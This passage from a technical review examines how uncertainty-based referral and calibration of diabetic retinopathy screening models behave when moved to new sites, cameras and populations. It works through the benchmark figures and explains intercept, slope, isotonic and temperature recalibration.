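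This curve understates how many patients a clinic would need to refer. The test ranks severe photographs only against one another, but a clinic would rank them alongside every other patient's. With Monte Carlo dropout, a severe photograph had higher entropy than an ordinary one in only 35% of pairs, probably because many severe cases are easy to recognise. A cut-off low enough to refer half of the severe cases would therefore probably refer more than half of the other patients. The plain network and two of the variational ones also missed some severe cases while reporting low uncertainty, so no clinician would see those cases.

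### From American to Indian photographs

The other experiment repeats the move from EyePACS to APTOS. The team trained on 35,126 EyePACS photographs and tested on 42,670 others from EyePACS and 2,929 from APTOS. Before any referral, all twelve methods ranked patients better on the Indian APTOS photographs (AUCs of 0.907 to 0.946) than on the EyePACS ones (0.832 to 0.925). England's screening programme sets a minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only the dropout methods met it on EyePACS, but nearly all the methods met it on APTOS, so a hospital that checked only these figures would have had no reason to worry.

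Referral lowered the AUC for most methods. The plain network's AUC fell from 0.922 with no referral to 0.801 with half of the photographs referred and 0.554, close to chance, with 70% referred. For the standard variational network (mean-field variational inference), the AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.938 with half referred and was 0.930 with 70% referred. Where a table cell has three figures, they are for no referral, half referred and 70% referred, in that order.

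| Method | AUC, EyePACS | AUC, APTOS | Accuracy, APTOS | Mistakes removed by referring half, EyePACS | Same, APTOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.874, 0.911, 0.949 | 0.922, 0.801, 0.554 | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% | 82% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914, 0.953, 0.974 | 0.940, 0.874, 0.653 | 86.8%, 88.1%, 88.2% | 86% | 55% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.903, 0.917, 0.950 | 0.942, 0.912, 0.674 | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% | 86% | 70% |
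| Variational network | 0.833, 0.855, 0.882 | 0.914, 0.938, 0.930 | 84.1%, 92.1%, 92.7% | 81% | 75% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies. The plain network got 13.8% of the APTOS photographs wrong, or about 404. In the more certain half, it got 12.4% wrong, or about 182, so referring the less certain half removed 55% of the mistakes. Referring a random half would have removed 50%.

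Band and colleagues interpret the falling AUC as a sign that using the uncertainty estimates to choose referrals was no better than choosing at random. But accuracy rose for all twelve methods when half of the photographs were referred, and when 70% were referred, it was below its starting value only for the plain network.

### Why AUC can fall while accuracy rises

The AUC compares diseased with healthy photographs only among those left after referral, so it depends on which photographs are referred. A made-up set of 100 photographs shows how much referral can change the AUC.

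| Predicted probability | Referable | Not referable | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 42 | Automated |
| 40% | 6 | 10 | Referred |
| 60% | 26 | 8 | Referred |
| 98% | 4 | 0 | Automated |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model is wrong about 18 of the 100 photographs, so its accuracy is 82%. Its AUC is 0.86. Predictions of 40% and 60% have the highest entropy, so the clinic refers those 50 photographs. The model is wrong about 4 of the other 50, so its accuracy rises to 92%. But the AUC drops to 0.75, because four of the eight remaining referable photographs have the same 2% score as the healthy ones.

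Referral worked in this example, leaving 4 mistakes where random referral would have left about 9. The AUC fell because referral removed most of the diseased photographs that the model ranked well, which gave the few confident misses much more weight in the AUC.

The same thing happened in the benchmark without any change of country. In the experiment on severe disease, the team ran the referral test on ordinary EyePACS photographs like those in the training data. When half the photographs were referred, the AUC fell for nine of the twelve methods, while accuracy rose for all twelve. One method, an ensemble of variational networks, fell from an AUC of 0.852 to 0.777 while its accuracy rose from 89.4% to 96.1%, because referral removed about four-fifths of its mistakes. A falling AUC is therefore not enough to show that the uncertainty estimates have failed.

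The team's conclusion still holds for two of the methods in the first table, the plain network and Monte Carlo dropout. With either method, referring half of the APTOS photographs removed 55% of the mistakes, barely more than the 50% expected from random referral. The ensemble removed 70%, much better than random, even though its AUC also fell. All four methods did worse than on photographs from the original population, and the variational network's performance fell the least.

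The benchmark's figures also give a hint about what kind of mistakes remained. Suppose every automated photograph has a score very close to 0 or 1. The AUC is then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

For the plain network with 70% of photographs referred, an AUC of 0.554 means that it labelled diseased eyes "referable" only about 11 percentage points more often than healthy eyes. Yet it labelled about 85% of the remaining photographs correctly. That can happen if nearly all of them are healthy and labelled healthy, or nearly all are diseased and labelled diseased. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.92 over all referral rates, and it would be low if few photographs were diseased. So the remaining photographs were probably mostly diseased, and most of the roughly 130 remaining mistakes were probably false alarms. Those would lead to unnecessary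 appointments, which are much less serious than missed disease.

The mix of grades in APTOS explains little of this. When the team resampled APTOS to match the mix in EyePACS, referral improved only slightly. They suspect that differences in cameras or patients are the cause.

The test always refers a fixed share of the new photographs, so it does not show how many a clinic would refer if it kept a fixed cut-off from the old site, as it normally would. With the plain network, an APTOS photograph had higher entropy than an EyePACS one in only 38% of pairs, and the best of the twelve methods reached 52%. A cut-off that sends half of the photographs to a clinician in the United States would therefore probably send fewer than half in India.

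### Choosing a method before the move

Monte Carlo dropout had the best AUC of the single networks on EyePACS at every referral rate, while the standard variational network was near the bottom. A developer choosing from these results would have picked Monte Carlo dropout. But on APTOS, with 70% referred, its AUC was 0.653, compared with 0.930 for the variational network.

Comparing calibration on APTOS would not have led to a better choice of method. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the variational network, 0.09 compared with 0.13, but its uncertainty estimates were much worse at identifying its wrong predictions.

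Some labelled photographs from the new country can help. The team set aside 733 APTOS photographs and used them, along with EyePACS photographs, to choose each method's settings, but not to train the models. The table gives the AUC on APTOS, averaged over all referral rates.

| Single network | Settings chosen on EyePACS only | Settings chosen with APTOS photographs too |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.747 | 0.760 |
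| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.797 | 0.861 |
| Radial variational | 0.777 | 0.917 |
| Standard variational | 0.887 | 0.843 |

The radial version, which draws its random weights differently, improved the most. The standard version got worse, so a site has to measure the effect for its own model.

Image processing also affects the results. The benchmark's software evens out the lighting in each photograph by subtracting the average colour around each point. Averaging over a somewhat wider area raised the ensemble's AUC on APTOS, with 70% referred, from 0.674 to 0.822, a larger change than many of the differences between methods. Processing may also help explain why Filos and colleagues got such different results, since they used another kind. But they also used a smaller network, and neither study separates the two causes.

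*Plex* (2022) describes large pretrained networks with added parts for estimating uncertainty, and reports results on the same move from EyePACS to APTOS. On EyePACS, the best earlier ensemble beat the largest Plex image model on every measure except ECE. On APTOS, Plex did better on every measure of prediction. The AUC averaged over referral rates fell from 0.950 on EyePACS to 0.779 on APTOS for the ensemble, and from 0.927 to 0.848 for Plex. In experiments that removed one ingredient at a time, the added parts improved results for retinopathy, but pretraining did not. Plex's drop in AUC is still large for a model built to be reliable.

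### When referral misses the missed cases

Before referral, the network in the RETINA Benchmark still ranked the Indian patients well. In a July 2026 study, Mardhani tested a model that lost that ability too. It combined the fixed features of RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, with an SNGP-style last layer that should become less certain far from the training data. Mardhani trained this layer on APTOS and applied it to the Chinese DDR photographs without retraining.

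| | APTOS, 366 photographs | DDR, 1,878 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Referable | 154 | 844 |
| Missed | 3 | 616 |
| False alarms | 30 | 137 |
| Missed after referring the most uncertain fifth | 0 | 519 |
| Missed after referring a random fifth (expected) | About 2 | About 493 |
| False alarms after referring the most uncertain fifth | 14 | 59 |

The results in the APTOS column are probably too favorable, because they come from validation photographs and this version of the layer was selected for high sensitivity. A version selected for overall fit missed 18.

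On DDR, the AUC was 0.583 and the model missed 73% of the referable cases. Referring the fifth of photographs with the highest entropy removed 97 of the 616 misses, while referring a random fifth would have removed about 123. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's predictions were, if anything, more certain for the diseased eyes it missed than for the other photographs. Referring by the variance of the score removed 138 misses, slightly more than random referral would have.

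Accuracy does not show this failure because it counts misses and false alarms together. Referral cut the total number of mistakes from 753 to 578, compared with about 603 for random referral, and accuracy on the automated photographs rose from 59.9% to 61.5%. The gain came from false alarms, which fell by more than half. A site that plots only accuracy would see a small improvement while most of the patients who need treatment go home with a clear result. The curve should show the number of missed cases separately.

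DDR being a harder collection than APTOS doesn't explain the result. A variational last layer trained on DDR itself, with the same RETFound features, missed 129 referable cases. Referring the fifth of photographs it was most uncertain about reduced the misses to 72, whereas referring a random fifth would have left about 103. So the features contained useful information about the DDR photographs that the layer trained on APTOS could not use. Boumeshed and colleagues' network, also trained only on APTOS, failed in the same direction in France. The small training sets may be part of the reason. Both studies trained on fewer than 3,000 APTOS photographs, compared with 35,126 from EyePACS in the RETINA Benchmark.

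### Comparing referral with a lower threshold

A model can also avoid misses without any measure of uncertainty, by lowering the probability threshold for labelling a photograph "referable". Mardhani included this as a control. On APTOS, lowering the threshold to 0.20 removed all the misses, as referral had done, but raised false alarms from 30 to 67. Models with ordinary, non-Bayesian last layers could also reach zero misses this way.

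The total number of photographs needing attention is nearly the same. With the lower threshold, the model flags 221 photographs, 154 of them with referable disease. With referral, a clinician reads 73 uncertain photographs and the model flags another 143, for a total of 216. The advantage of referral is that a clinician checks the 73 uncertain photographs before any of those patients gets a specialist appointment, and 48 of them turn out not to need one.

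This advantage depends on the model ranking patients with referable disease above those without it, because neither a threshold nor a referral rule can make up for poor ranking. On DDR, the layer trained on APTOS still missed 10 cases at a threshold of 0.01, while raising false alarms for 1,018 of the 1,034 patients without referable disease. Even the variational layer trained on DDR produced 979 false alarms at a threshold that missed no cases.

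### A very large benchmark without a new site

In November 2026, Jebeli and colleagues published the largest comparison so far, using more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. It covers diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They tested a network pretrained on everyday images, a version of it trained with a loss function meant to improve calibration, and RETFound-Green, which is pretrained on retinal photographs. They trained only the last layer of each.

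No method was best for all three diseases. For glaucoma, averaging predictions over altered copies of each photograph let the everyday network handle 60.8% of cases automatically at a 5% error rate, compared with 43.7% using the plain probability. For retinopathy, the same method made referral worse. The table gives the retinopathy error rate averaged over all possible shares of automated cases.

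| Uncertainty score | Everyday network | RETFound-Green | Network with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 16.7% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, spread | 17.8% | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| Altered copies, spread | 18.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 16.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 21.6% | 21.2% | 27.4% |

The plain probability does about as well as any other score, whereas Leibig and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. Mutual information, the part of the entropy that should reflect model uncertainty, does badly in all three columns. It was also the weakest of the scores Mardhani tried on the layer trained on DDR. But both studies varied only the last layer of a fixed network, so they provide little evidence about mutual information from fully separate networks.

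Referral did little to make automated screening for retinopathy possible. If a programme accepted a 5% error rate, it could automate 6.0% of the photographs by taking those with the highest predicted probability of disease, which was the best ranking. The best uncertainty score would let it automate 5.3%.

These numbers look much worse than the RETINA Benchmark's, but the task also seems harder. Jebeli and colleagues appear to count any retinopathy as positive, including mild cases, although they describe the positives as referable disease. They report 1,857 positives in APTOS, where only 1,487 photographs are referable, and 731 in Messidor-2, where about 457 are. A programme that refers patients from grade 2 upwards could probably automate more than 6%.

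Despite its 32 datasets, this benchmark does not test a model at an unseen site. The test photographs are those the original publishers had marked for testing, and all the others went into training and validation. Each dataset in the retinopathy test pool therefore also supplied training photographs, so the network was trained on the cameras, patients and grading habits that appear in the test. About two-thirds of the test pool comes from DDR. EyePACS and APTOS supplied only training photographs.

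A network trained on pooled datasets can learn to recognise the source of a photograph, perhaps from its colour or border, and use the source's prevalence of retinopathy as a clue. For example, all 257 photographs in the TJDR dataset show retinopathy, against 8% in the second version of the RFMiD dataset. Relying on the source helps on test photographs from the same sources but is useless or harmful at a new clinic.

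*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a similar design, pooling 39,970 photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2. No patient appears in both the training and test data, which prevents one kind of leak, but both sets still contain photographs from all three sources. The method is relevant to the misses on DDR because it divides model uncertainty among the grades, so a programme can give more weight to doubt about serious disease than to doubt between no disease and mild disease.

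The RETINA Benchmark shows how much pooled results can obscure weaker performance on one dataset. For the plain network, the AUC averaged over all referral rates was 0.892 on EyePACS and 0.747 on APTOS. On the two together it was 0.888, because APTOS made up only 6% of the photographs. Jebeli and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their confidence intervals, which cover chance variation among their test photographs but not differences between sites. Testing for a new site would mean leaving a whole dataset out of training, testing on it alone, and repeating this for each of the others.

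### Poor photographs and other eye diseases

A clinic will also get photographs that nobody can grade and photographs of eyes with other diseases. In principle, the model's uncertainty should be high for both, so that a clinician sees them, but there is little evidence that it is.

A network that has learned to look for lesions may give a poor photograph a confident "no disease", because blur and darkness hide small lesions and an eye without visible lesions looks healthy. The APTOS photographs are a partial test of this. Many have blur, dim backgrounds or odd effects at the edges, and most methods in the RETINA Benchmark were more certain about them than about EyePACS photographs. But APTOS differs from EyePACS in many other ways, including having more advanced disease, which is easy to recognise.

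Jebeli and colleagues show one photograph in which the centre of the retina is partly hidden. Their model for macular degeneration, which affects that area, gave a confident positive result, but their models disagreed enough to warn a clinician. One photograph can't show how often that warning would appear. Their benchmark also lists 13,585 photographs from DDR, although only 12,522 are gradable. It may therefore include about a thousand ungradable photographs labelled as disease or no disease, and the pooled results cannot show how the models handled them.

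Checking image quality separately before the model runs is safer than relying on the model's uncertainty. If a photograph fails the check, staff can retake it while the patient is still in the clinic.

If a patient has glaucoma but no diabetic damage, "no referable retinopathy" is the right answer, and a good model should give it with low uncertainty. An uncertainty score for retinopathy therefore will not flag this patient, and a programme that wants to find glaucoma needs a model or a clinician to check for it. Uncertainty can help find another eye disease only when that disease makes the model's answer about retinopathy doubtful, for example by causing bleeding that resembles diabetic damage.

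Leibig and colleagues found that whether a network's uncertainty responds to unfamiliar images depends on the task the network was trained for, and that the uncertainty can be made more robust. Jebeli and colleagues' pool includes collections that cover many eye diseases, such as RFMiD, but the models were also trained on photographs from those collections, so those diseases were not new to them.

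A site can check both cases with photographs it already has. It can run the model, with the cut-off it plans to use, on a few hundred photographs that its graders rejected as unreadable and a few hundred that show other eye diseases. If the model refers the unreadable photographs no more often than ordinary ones, its uncertainty can't replace a quality check.

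## Checking calibration at the new site and correcting it

Referring uncertain cases works if a model's confidence is lower for the predictions it gets wrong. A site that acts on the probabilities themselves, for example by treating every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, also needs them to match how often the outcome occurs among its own patients. To check this, the site needs outcome data from those patients, which it can then use to correct the model.

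### Collecting local outcomes

A hospital can run the model on consecutive patients, hide its predictions from staff, and record what happens to each patient. If staff could see the predictions and prevented some deaths, the model would seem to have overestimated the risk. In retinal screening, graders should read a random sample of all the photographs, because they would not find the cases the model misses if they read only the ones it flags.

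Recalibration fits the model to the local labels, including any mistakes in them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that if annotators at a new site use different grading rules, correcting for the difference may require adjusting the labels or regrading some of the images.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) suggest having at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. That takes about 3,300 patients if 6% have the outcome, or about 770 photographs if 26% show referable retinopathy.

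A smaller sample is enough to check whether predictions are too high or too low on average. With 50 events among 833 patients, the observed rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 7.6%, so an average prediction of 12% is clearly too high. Checking whether high and low predictions are too far apart takes more data. The usual measure is the calibration slope, which should be 1. For a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.8, a sample of 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without could easily give a slope from 0.6 to 1.4. With 200 of each, the range is about 0.8 to 1.2.

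### Average risk, intercept and slope

Suppose a model gives 1,600 patients a 5% risk of death and 400 patients a 40% risk. It predicts 240 deaths among the 2,000 patients, a mean risk of 12%, but only 120 (6%) die.

The correction uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The approximate shift is

$$\mathrm{logit}(0.06)-\mathrm{logit}(0.12)=-2.75-(-1.99)=-0.76$$

Adding −0.76 to a patient's logit multiplies the odds by 0.47, so a risk of 12% becomes 6%. But the patients in this example have different risks, and the same shift lowers their average only to 6.7%, because the relationship between logits and probabilities is not linear. The shift that makes the average prediction match the observed rate is called the calibration intercept. Statistical software calculates it, and here it is −0.89. The intercept is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are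 too high.

To check the spread of the predictions, one fits a second number to the local outcomes:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\times\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

The multiplier b is the calibration slope. Suppose 53 of the 1,600 lower-risk patients (3.3%) and 67 of the 400 higher-risk patients (16.8%) die. The fit gives b = 0.70 and a = −1.32. The slope is below 1 because the model exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Some papers report −1.32 as the intercept, but it depends on the slope, so it does not show whether predictions are right on average. The intercept for checking that is −0.89, which comes from a fit with b fixed at 1.

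### Curves, subgroups and disease grades

A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk. The simplest version sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups of equal size and plots a point for each group. Every point needs a confidence interval. If 4 of the 40 patients in a group have the outcome, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 23%. With 40 of 400, it runs from about 7% to 13%. Photographs of a patient's two eyes tend to have similar grades, so treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

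The curve can show errors that the intercept and slope miss. For example, a model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 even though its predicted risks are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

The site should then repeat the checks for groups such as age bands, sexes, wards and cameras. The guideline of 200 events applies to each curve, so for a small group the site may be able to compare only the average predicted and observed risks.

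Retinal models also need a calibration check for each grade. For example, the site compares the average predicted probability of grade 3 with the share of photographs that are grade 3. It can also draw separate calibration curves for "grade 1 or worse", "grade 2 or worse" and so on. A site can learn less about rare grades. Messidor-2 has only 35 photographs of proliferative disease, so if a model identifies a third of them, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 49%.

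### What the expected calibration error can hide

The usual ten equal-width bins work badly when the outcome is rare. If every predicted risk is below 10%, all the patients fall into one bin, and ECE compares only the average prediction with the average outcome. Suppose half the patients have a real risk of 9% and the other half 1%. A model that swapped the two risks would have an ECE of 0, even though it ranked the patients backwards.

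The ECE can also look small when an outcome is rare. In the worked example, the average predicted risk is twice as high as it should be and the ECE is 0.06. A model that predicted 1.2% for an outcome that occurred in 0.6% of patients would also double the risk, but its ECE would be only 0.006.

Errors for different groups can cancel within a bin. If a model gives a 15% risk to everyone in a population with equal numbers of men and women, and 25% of the men and 5% of the women have the outcome, the ECE is 0. Separate calibration curves for men and women would show the errors.

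ECE can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated when the test set is small. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* notes that ECE is sensitive to the size of the test set. With 366 photographs spread evenly across ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome. But it also reflects how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, so it can't replace the calibration curve.

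### Choosing a correction

The table applies the common corrections to the worked example.

| Method | Assumption about the error | Risk for the 1,600 patients | Risk for the 400 patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | Risks are too close to 50% or too far from it | 2.6% | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| Intercept only | Every logit is off by the same amount | 2.1% | 21.5% | 6.0% |
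| Logistic recalibration | The error in the logits follows a straight line | 3.3% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| Isotonic regression | The order of the risks is right | 3.3% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| Retraining | The local data are sufficient to learn from | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |
| Observed | – | 3.3% | 16.8% | 6.0% |

For a yes-or-no outcome, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with a fixed at 0 and b equal to 1/T, where T is the temperature. The best fit here is T = 0.81, which makes the predictions more extreme, although the calibration slope shows they were already too extreme. The risks are all below 50%, and temperature scaling can lower them only by moving them further from 50%.

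Temperature scaling can also fail on the kind of data a model was trained on. In *RetinaGuard* (2026), the ECE of a retinal screening model was 0.123 before temperature scaling and 0.126 after it.

*CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and offset for each grade. The five retinopathy models tested had ECEs of 0.173 to 0.270 on photographs from the same three datasets as the training data. Temperature scaling lowered these to between 0.055 and 0.149, and vector scaling to between 0.025 and 0.036. The separate offsets probably helped because training gave rare grades extra weight, and a single temperature can't undo that.

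An intercept-only adjustment changes predictions in the same way as the prevalence formula, but the site estimates the size of the change from local outcomes, so it does not need to know the old prevalence. The adjustment corrects the average predicted risk, but if the slope is wrong, some patients' predicted risks will still be too high and others' too low. In the example, it lowers the predicted risk for the 1,600 patients to 2.1%, although 3.3% of them die.

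Logistic recalibration matches the example exactly because it fits two numbers and the example has only two groups. Real patients have many different levels of risk, so the correction may not fit all of them, and the site should redraw the calibration curve afterward.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a series of steps. It sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed rate falls as the predicted risk rises. If four equal groups have observed rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 15%, it merges the middle two and gives both 5%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data because each step depends only on the patients in it.

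A site with about 50 local events should usually adjust only the intercept, while one with 200 or more can reasonably fit the slope as well. Either site has to test the correction on patients whose outcomes it did not use for the fit, and repeat the check later because calibration can drift over the years.

### Why recalibration can't repair a poor ranking

Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, never changes which of two patients has the higher predicted risk. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. If a model gives a dying patient a lower risk than a healthy one, none of these methods will put them in the right order. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.69 both before correction and after each of the four recalibration methods.

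Correcting different groups separately is a partial exception. If one camera makes every predicted risk too high and another makes every predicted risk too low, correcting them separately can improve the ranking of patients across the clinic. The ranking among patients photographed with the same camera doesn't change.

Retraining changes how the model uses its inputs, so it can improve the ranking. Further training improved the ranking for one outcome in the Chicago hospital study. But a model with millions of weights can easily overfit a few hundred local patients, so a site with little data may do better to retrain only the last layer.

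### Retinal models at a new site

In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a grading model on the Indian APTOS photographs and tested it on the French Messidor-2 collection. The model averages the outputs of two networks. One gives rare grades extra weight in training, and the other also penalises errors more the further they are from the true grade. The figures are averages over three training runs.

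| Referable retinopathy | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| ECE | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| Sensitivity at the threshold chosen on APTOS | 94.6% | 41.5% |
| Specificity at the same threshold | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The model missed about 267 of the 457 referable photographs in Messidor-2 and raised very few false alarms, which suggests that its probabilities were too low. ECE is computed here over bins of predicted risk, so the average prediction can't differ from the observed rate by more than the ECE. Since 26.2% of the photographs show referable disease, the average prediction was at least 10%. If it was 10%, matching the observed rate would require adding roughly 1.1 to every logit.

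An AUC of 0.861 suggests that local recalibration could help, though catching more disease would also mean more false alarms. Sheng and colleagues recommend recalibrating locally but tested only a lower threshold, chosen to catch at least 99% of referable cases in APTOS validation data. It caught 67.9% in Messidor-2, with large differences between the three runs. Swin-Tiny, a newer network in the same comparison, was better at ranking on Messidor-2 (AUC 0.877) but worse at estimating risk (Brier score 0.173 against 0.158).

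The results by grade show why one overall figure is not enough. When the model chose the grade with the highest probability, it labelled 85.8% of the French photographs as showing no disease, although only 58.3% actually showed none. Sheng and colleagues then tried grade cut-offs chosen on APTOS, which reduced the severe or proliferative cases graded too low from about 85 to 50 out of 110. But the model still graded about 264 of the 347 moderate cases 0 or 1, below the referral boundary.

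A small local sample can help adjust the cut-offs between grades. Sulman and colleagues trained models on DDR and APTOS and tested them on EyePACS. For each photograph, they calculated an average grade weighted by the predicted probabilities, so a photograph with equal probabilities of grades 1 and 2 scored 1.5. They used 200 labelled EyePACS photographs to choose new cut-offs for these scores.

For one model, the new cut-offs raised agreement with the human grades from 0.524 to 0.597 on the kappa scale. They added only 0.011 for a model whose training data included EyePACS, so most of the first model's gain came from correcting for the new site. But the model trained with EyePACS data had started at 0.746, so the new cut-offs closed only about a third of the gap between the two. A plain network gained less, rising from 0.547 to 0.565. Kappa measures agreement on grades, so the experiment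 does not show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

### Does recalibrating at home help elsewhere?

Developers often recalibrate a model on data from its original site and then distribute the corrected version. This fixes training errors that would persist at every site, such as those caused by giving rare grades extra weight, but it can't account for differences that first appear at the new site.

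Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, tested whether recalibrating on one collection of photographs improves calibration on another. For nine models that detect any retinopathy, they fitted isotonic regression on photographs from the ODIR collection and applied it unchanged to 366 APTOS photographs. The models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) on APTOS fell from between 0.150 and 0.221 to between 0.073 and 0.142. On other ODIR photographs, the corrected models had ECEs between 0.039 and 0.072. Recalibrating on ODIR therefore helped on APTOS, but less than it did on ODIR. With only 366 photographs, chance may explain a good part of the remaining error on APTOS.

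For one of the nine models, the ECE on APTOS fell from 0.164 to 0.124, but the Brier score rose from 0.180 to 0.190, meaning its predictions got slightly worse overall by that measure. The best models had much higher AUCs on APTOS (about 0.92) than on ODIR (about 0.76). One likely reason is that ODIR's labels apply to the whole patient, so a healthy eye counts as diseased if the other eye has retinopathy. A correction fitted to such labels is poorly suited to estimating whether an APTOS photograph shows retinopathy.

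*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compared far more methods, using 420 models and eight tasks, one of which was to train on EyePACS and test on APTOS and Messidor. The team fitted every correction on data from the original site. Adding a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, improved the calibration of single models on the new data. The team labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class and used about one texture for every ten ordinary images.

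Temperature scaling with the textures makes the model less confident about all its predictions. This helps when the model is overconfident at the new site but can worsen calibration at the original site, a trade-off that appeared on the retinal task. After recalibration, no special training method consistently beat ordinary training.

For ensembles, recalibrating each network before averaging the predictions gave better calibration on new data than recalibrating the average. Adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse, including on the retinal task. Ensembles were better calibrated than single networks, and networks with broad pretraining were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, none of the methods used outcomes from the new site.

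Eniolade's May 2026 study of kidney disease, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, is an extreme example. Eniolade trained five simple models on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and recalibrated them on another 60. On the remaining 61 patients, every model had an AUC of 1.00, and the best-calibrated version of each had an ECE between 0.000 and 0.022. When Eniolade applied these versions to 97 of the 100 patients in a free demonstration extract of MIMIC-IV, the ECEs rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, and the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58.

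The sample is too small to show how kidney models usually perform, and the test was unusually hard. Only 23 of the 97 patients had kidney disease (23.7%, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data). Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing in MIMIC, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients.

The logistic regression model probably gave nearly all 97 patients a risk close to 100%, since its ECE was 0.761 and giving everyone exactly 100% would produce an ECE of 0.763. A change in prevalence alone would have left the AUCs near 1. The home recalibration may have made the errors more extreme, because isotonic regression turns almost every risk into 0% or 100% when a score separates sick and healthy patients perfectly.

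Recalibrating on the MIMIC patients would not have made these models useful, because a well-calibrated model with an AUC near 0.5 can do little more than give everyone a risk of about 24%. A site with results like these should first check its inputs and then consider retraining.

### Correcting for new equipment without labels

A new scanner may shift all of a model's scores before anyone has collected outcomes. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which replaces each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile of the old scanner's distribution.

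The team tested this on breast-cancer screening with scanners from three other manufacturers. On one scanner, the correction raised the model's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, this sum barely changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. In one comparison, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for good results.

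The method assumes that prevalence has stayed about the same and that the model still ranks patients well. Neither assumption holds when the model moves from APTOS to Messidor-2. Matching the APTOS scores would push the average predicted risk towards 40.6%, the share of referable disease in APTOS. Sheng and colleagues' model would go from underestimating the risk to overestimating it by about 14 percentage points. If staff at the new site know its prevalence, they can resample the old cases to match it before aligning the scores.

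*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* avoids the assumption about prevalence by using a larger model. Both models score the same unlabelled images from the new scanner, and the method adds the same number to all the small model's logits so that its predictions match the large model's as closely as possible. The F1 score of one small model rose from 0.725 to 0.762, the same as with a cut-off chosen using labels from the new scanner. Five images, containing about 150 cells, were enough to get close to this result. With the share of dividing cells changed to 20% or 60%, the method's F1 scores were 0.061 to 0.083 higher than those from keeping the old share of positive results.

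This works only if the large model performs well on images from the new scanner. A retinal clinic can't assume that it will, since two of the three pretrained networks that Poyrazer and colleagues tested were much worse at ranking photographs from Messidor-2 than those from APTOS.

The same team also used the new scanner's images to recalculate the averages and spreads that some networks store during training and use to rescale their features. Together with the shift in logits, this raised the F1 score to 0.777. The recalculation changes the features, so it can also change the ranking.

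Another option is to change the photographs before they reach the model. In *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a grading network on EyePACS photographs from one camera brand. They then trained a second network to make photographs from another brand look like those from the first, without using any grades from the new brand. The grading network's agreement with human grades (kappa) was 0.877 on the original brand. Converting the photographs raised kappa for three of the four other brands, from 0.811 to 0.852, 0.737 to 0.781 and 0.796 to 0.804, and lowered it slightly for the fourth, from 0.743 to 0.740.

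An image converter can also remove real lesions or add false ones. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by having their version learn only what to add to the original photograph and by discouraging large changes during training. The standard version did better on one camera brand (0.782) but lowered agreement on two others. Yang and colleagues did not measure calibration, so a clinic would still have to check the probabilities after converting its photographs.

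Most of these methods need a batch of images from the new equipment. *CF-NODE* (Sabarish G and Parashar, 2026) corrects each photograph separately, which suits a clinic that receives photographs from many cameras. It weakens the image features that the network relies on most and measures how far the predicted grade falls. If the grade falls consistently, it makes the prediction more confident. It also averages predictions over flipped and rotated copies of the photograph and adjusts them towards the grade frequencies in EyePACS, the network's training dataset.

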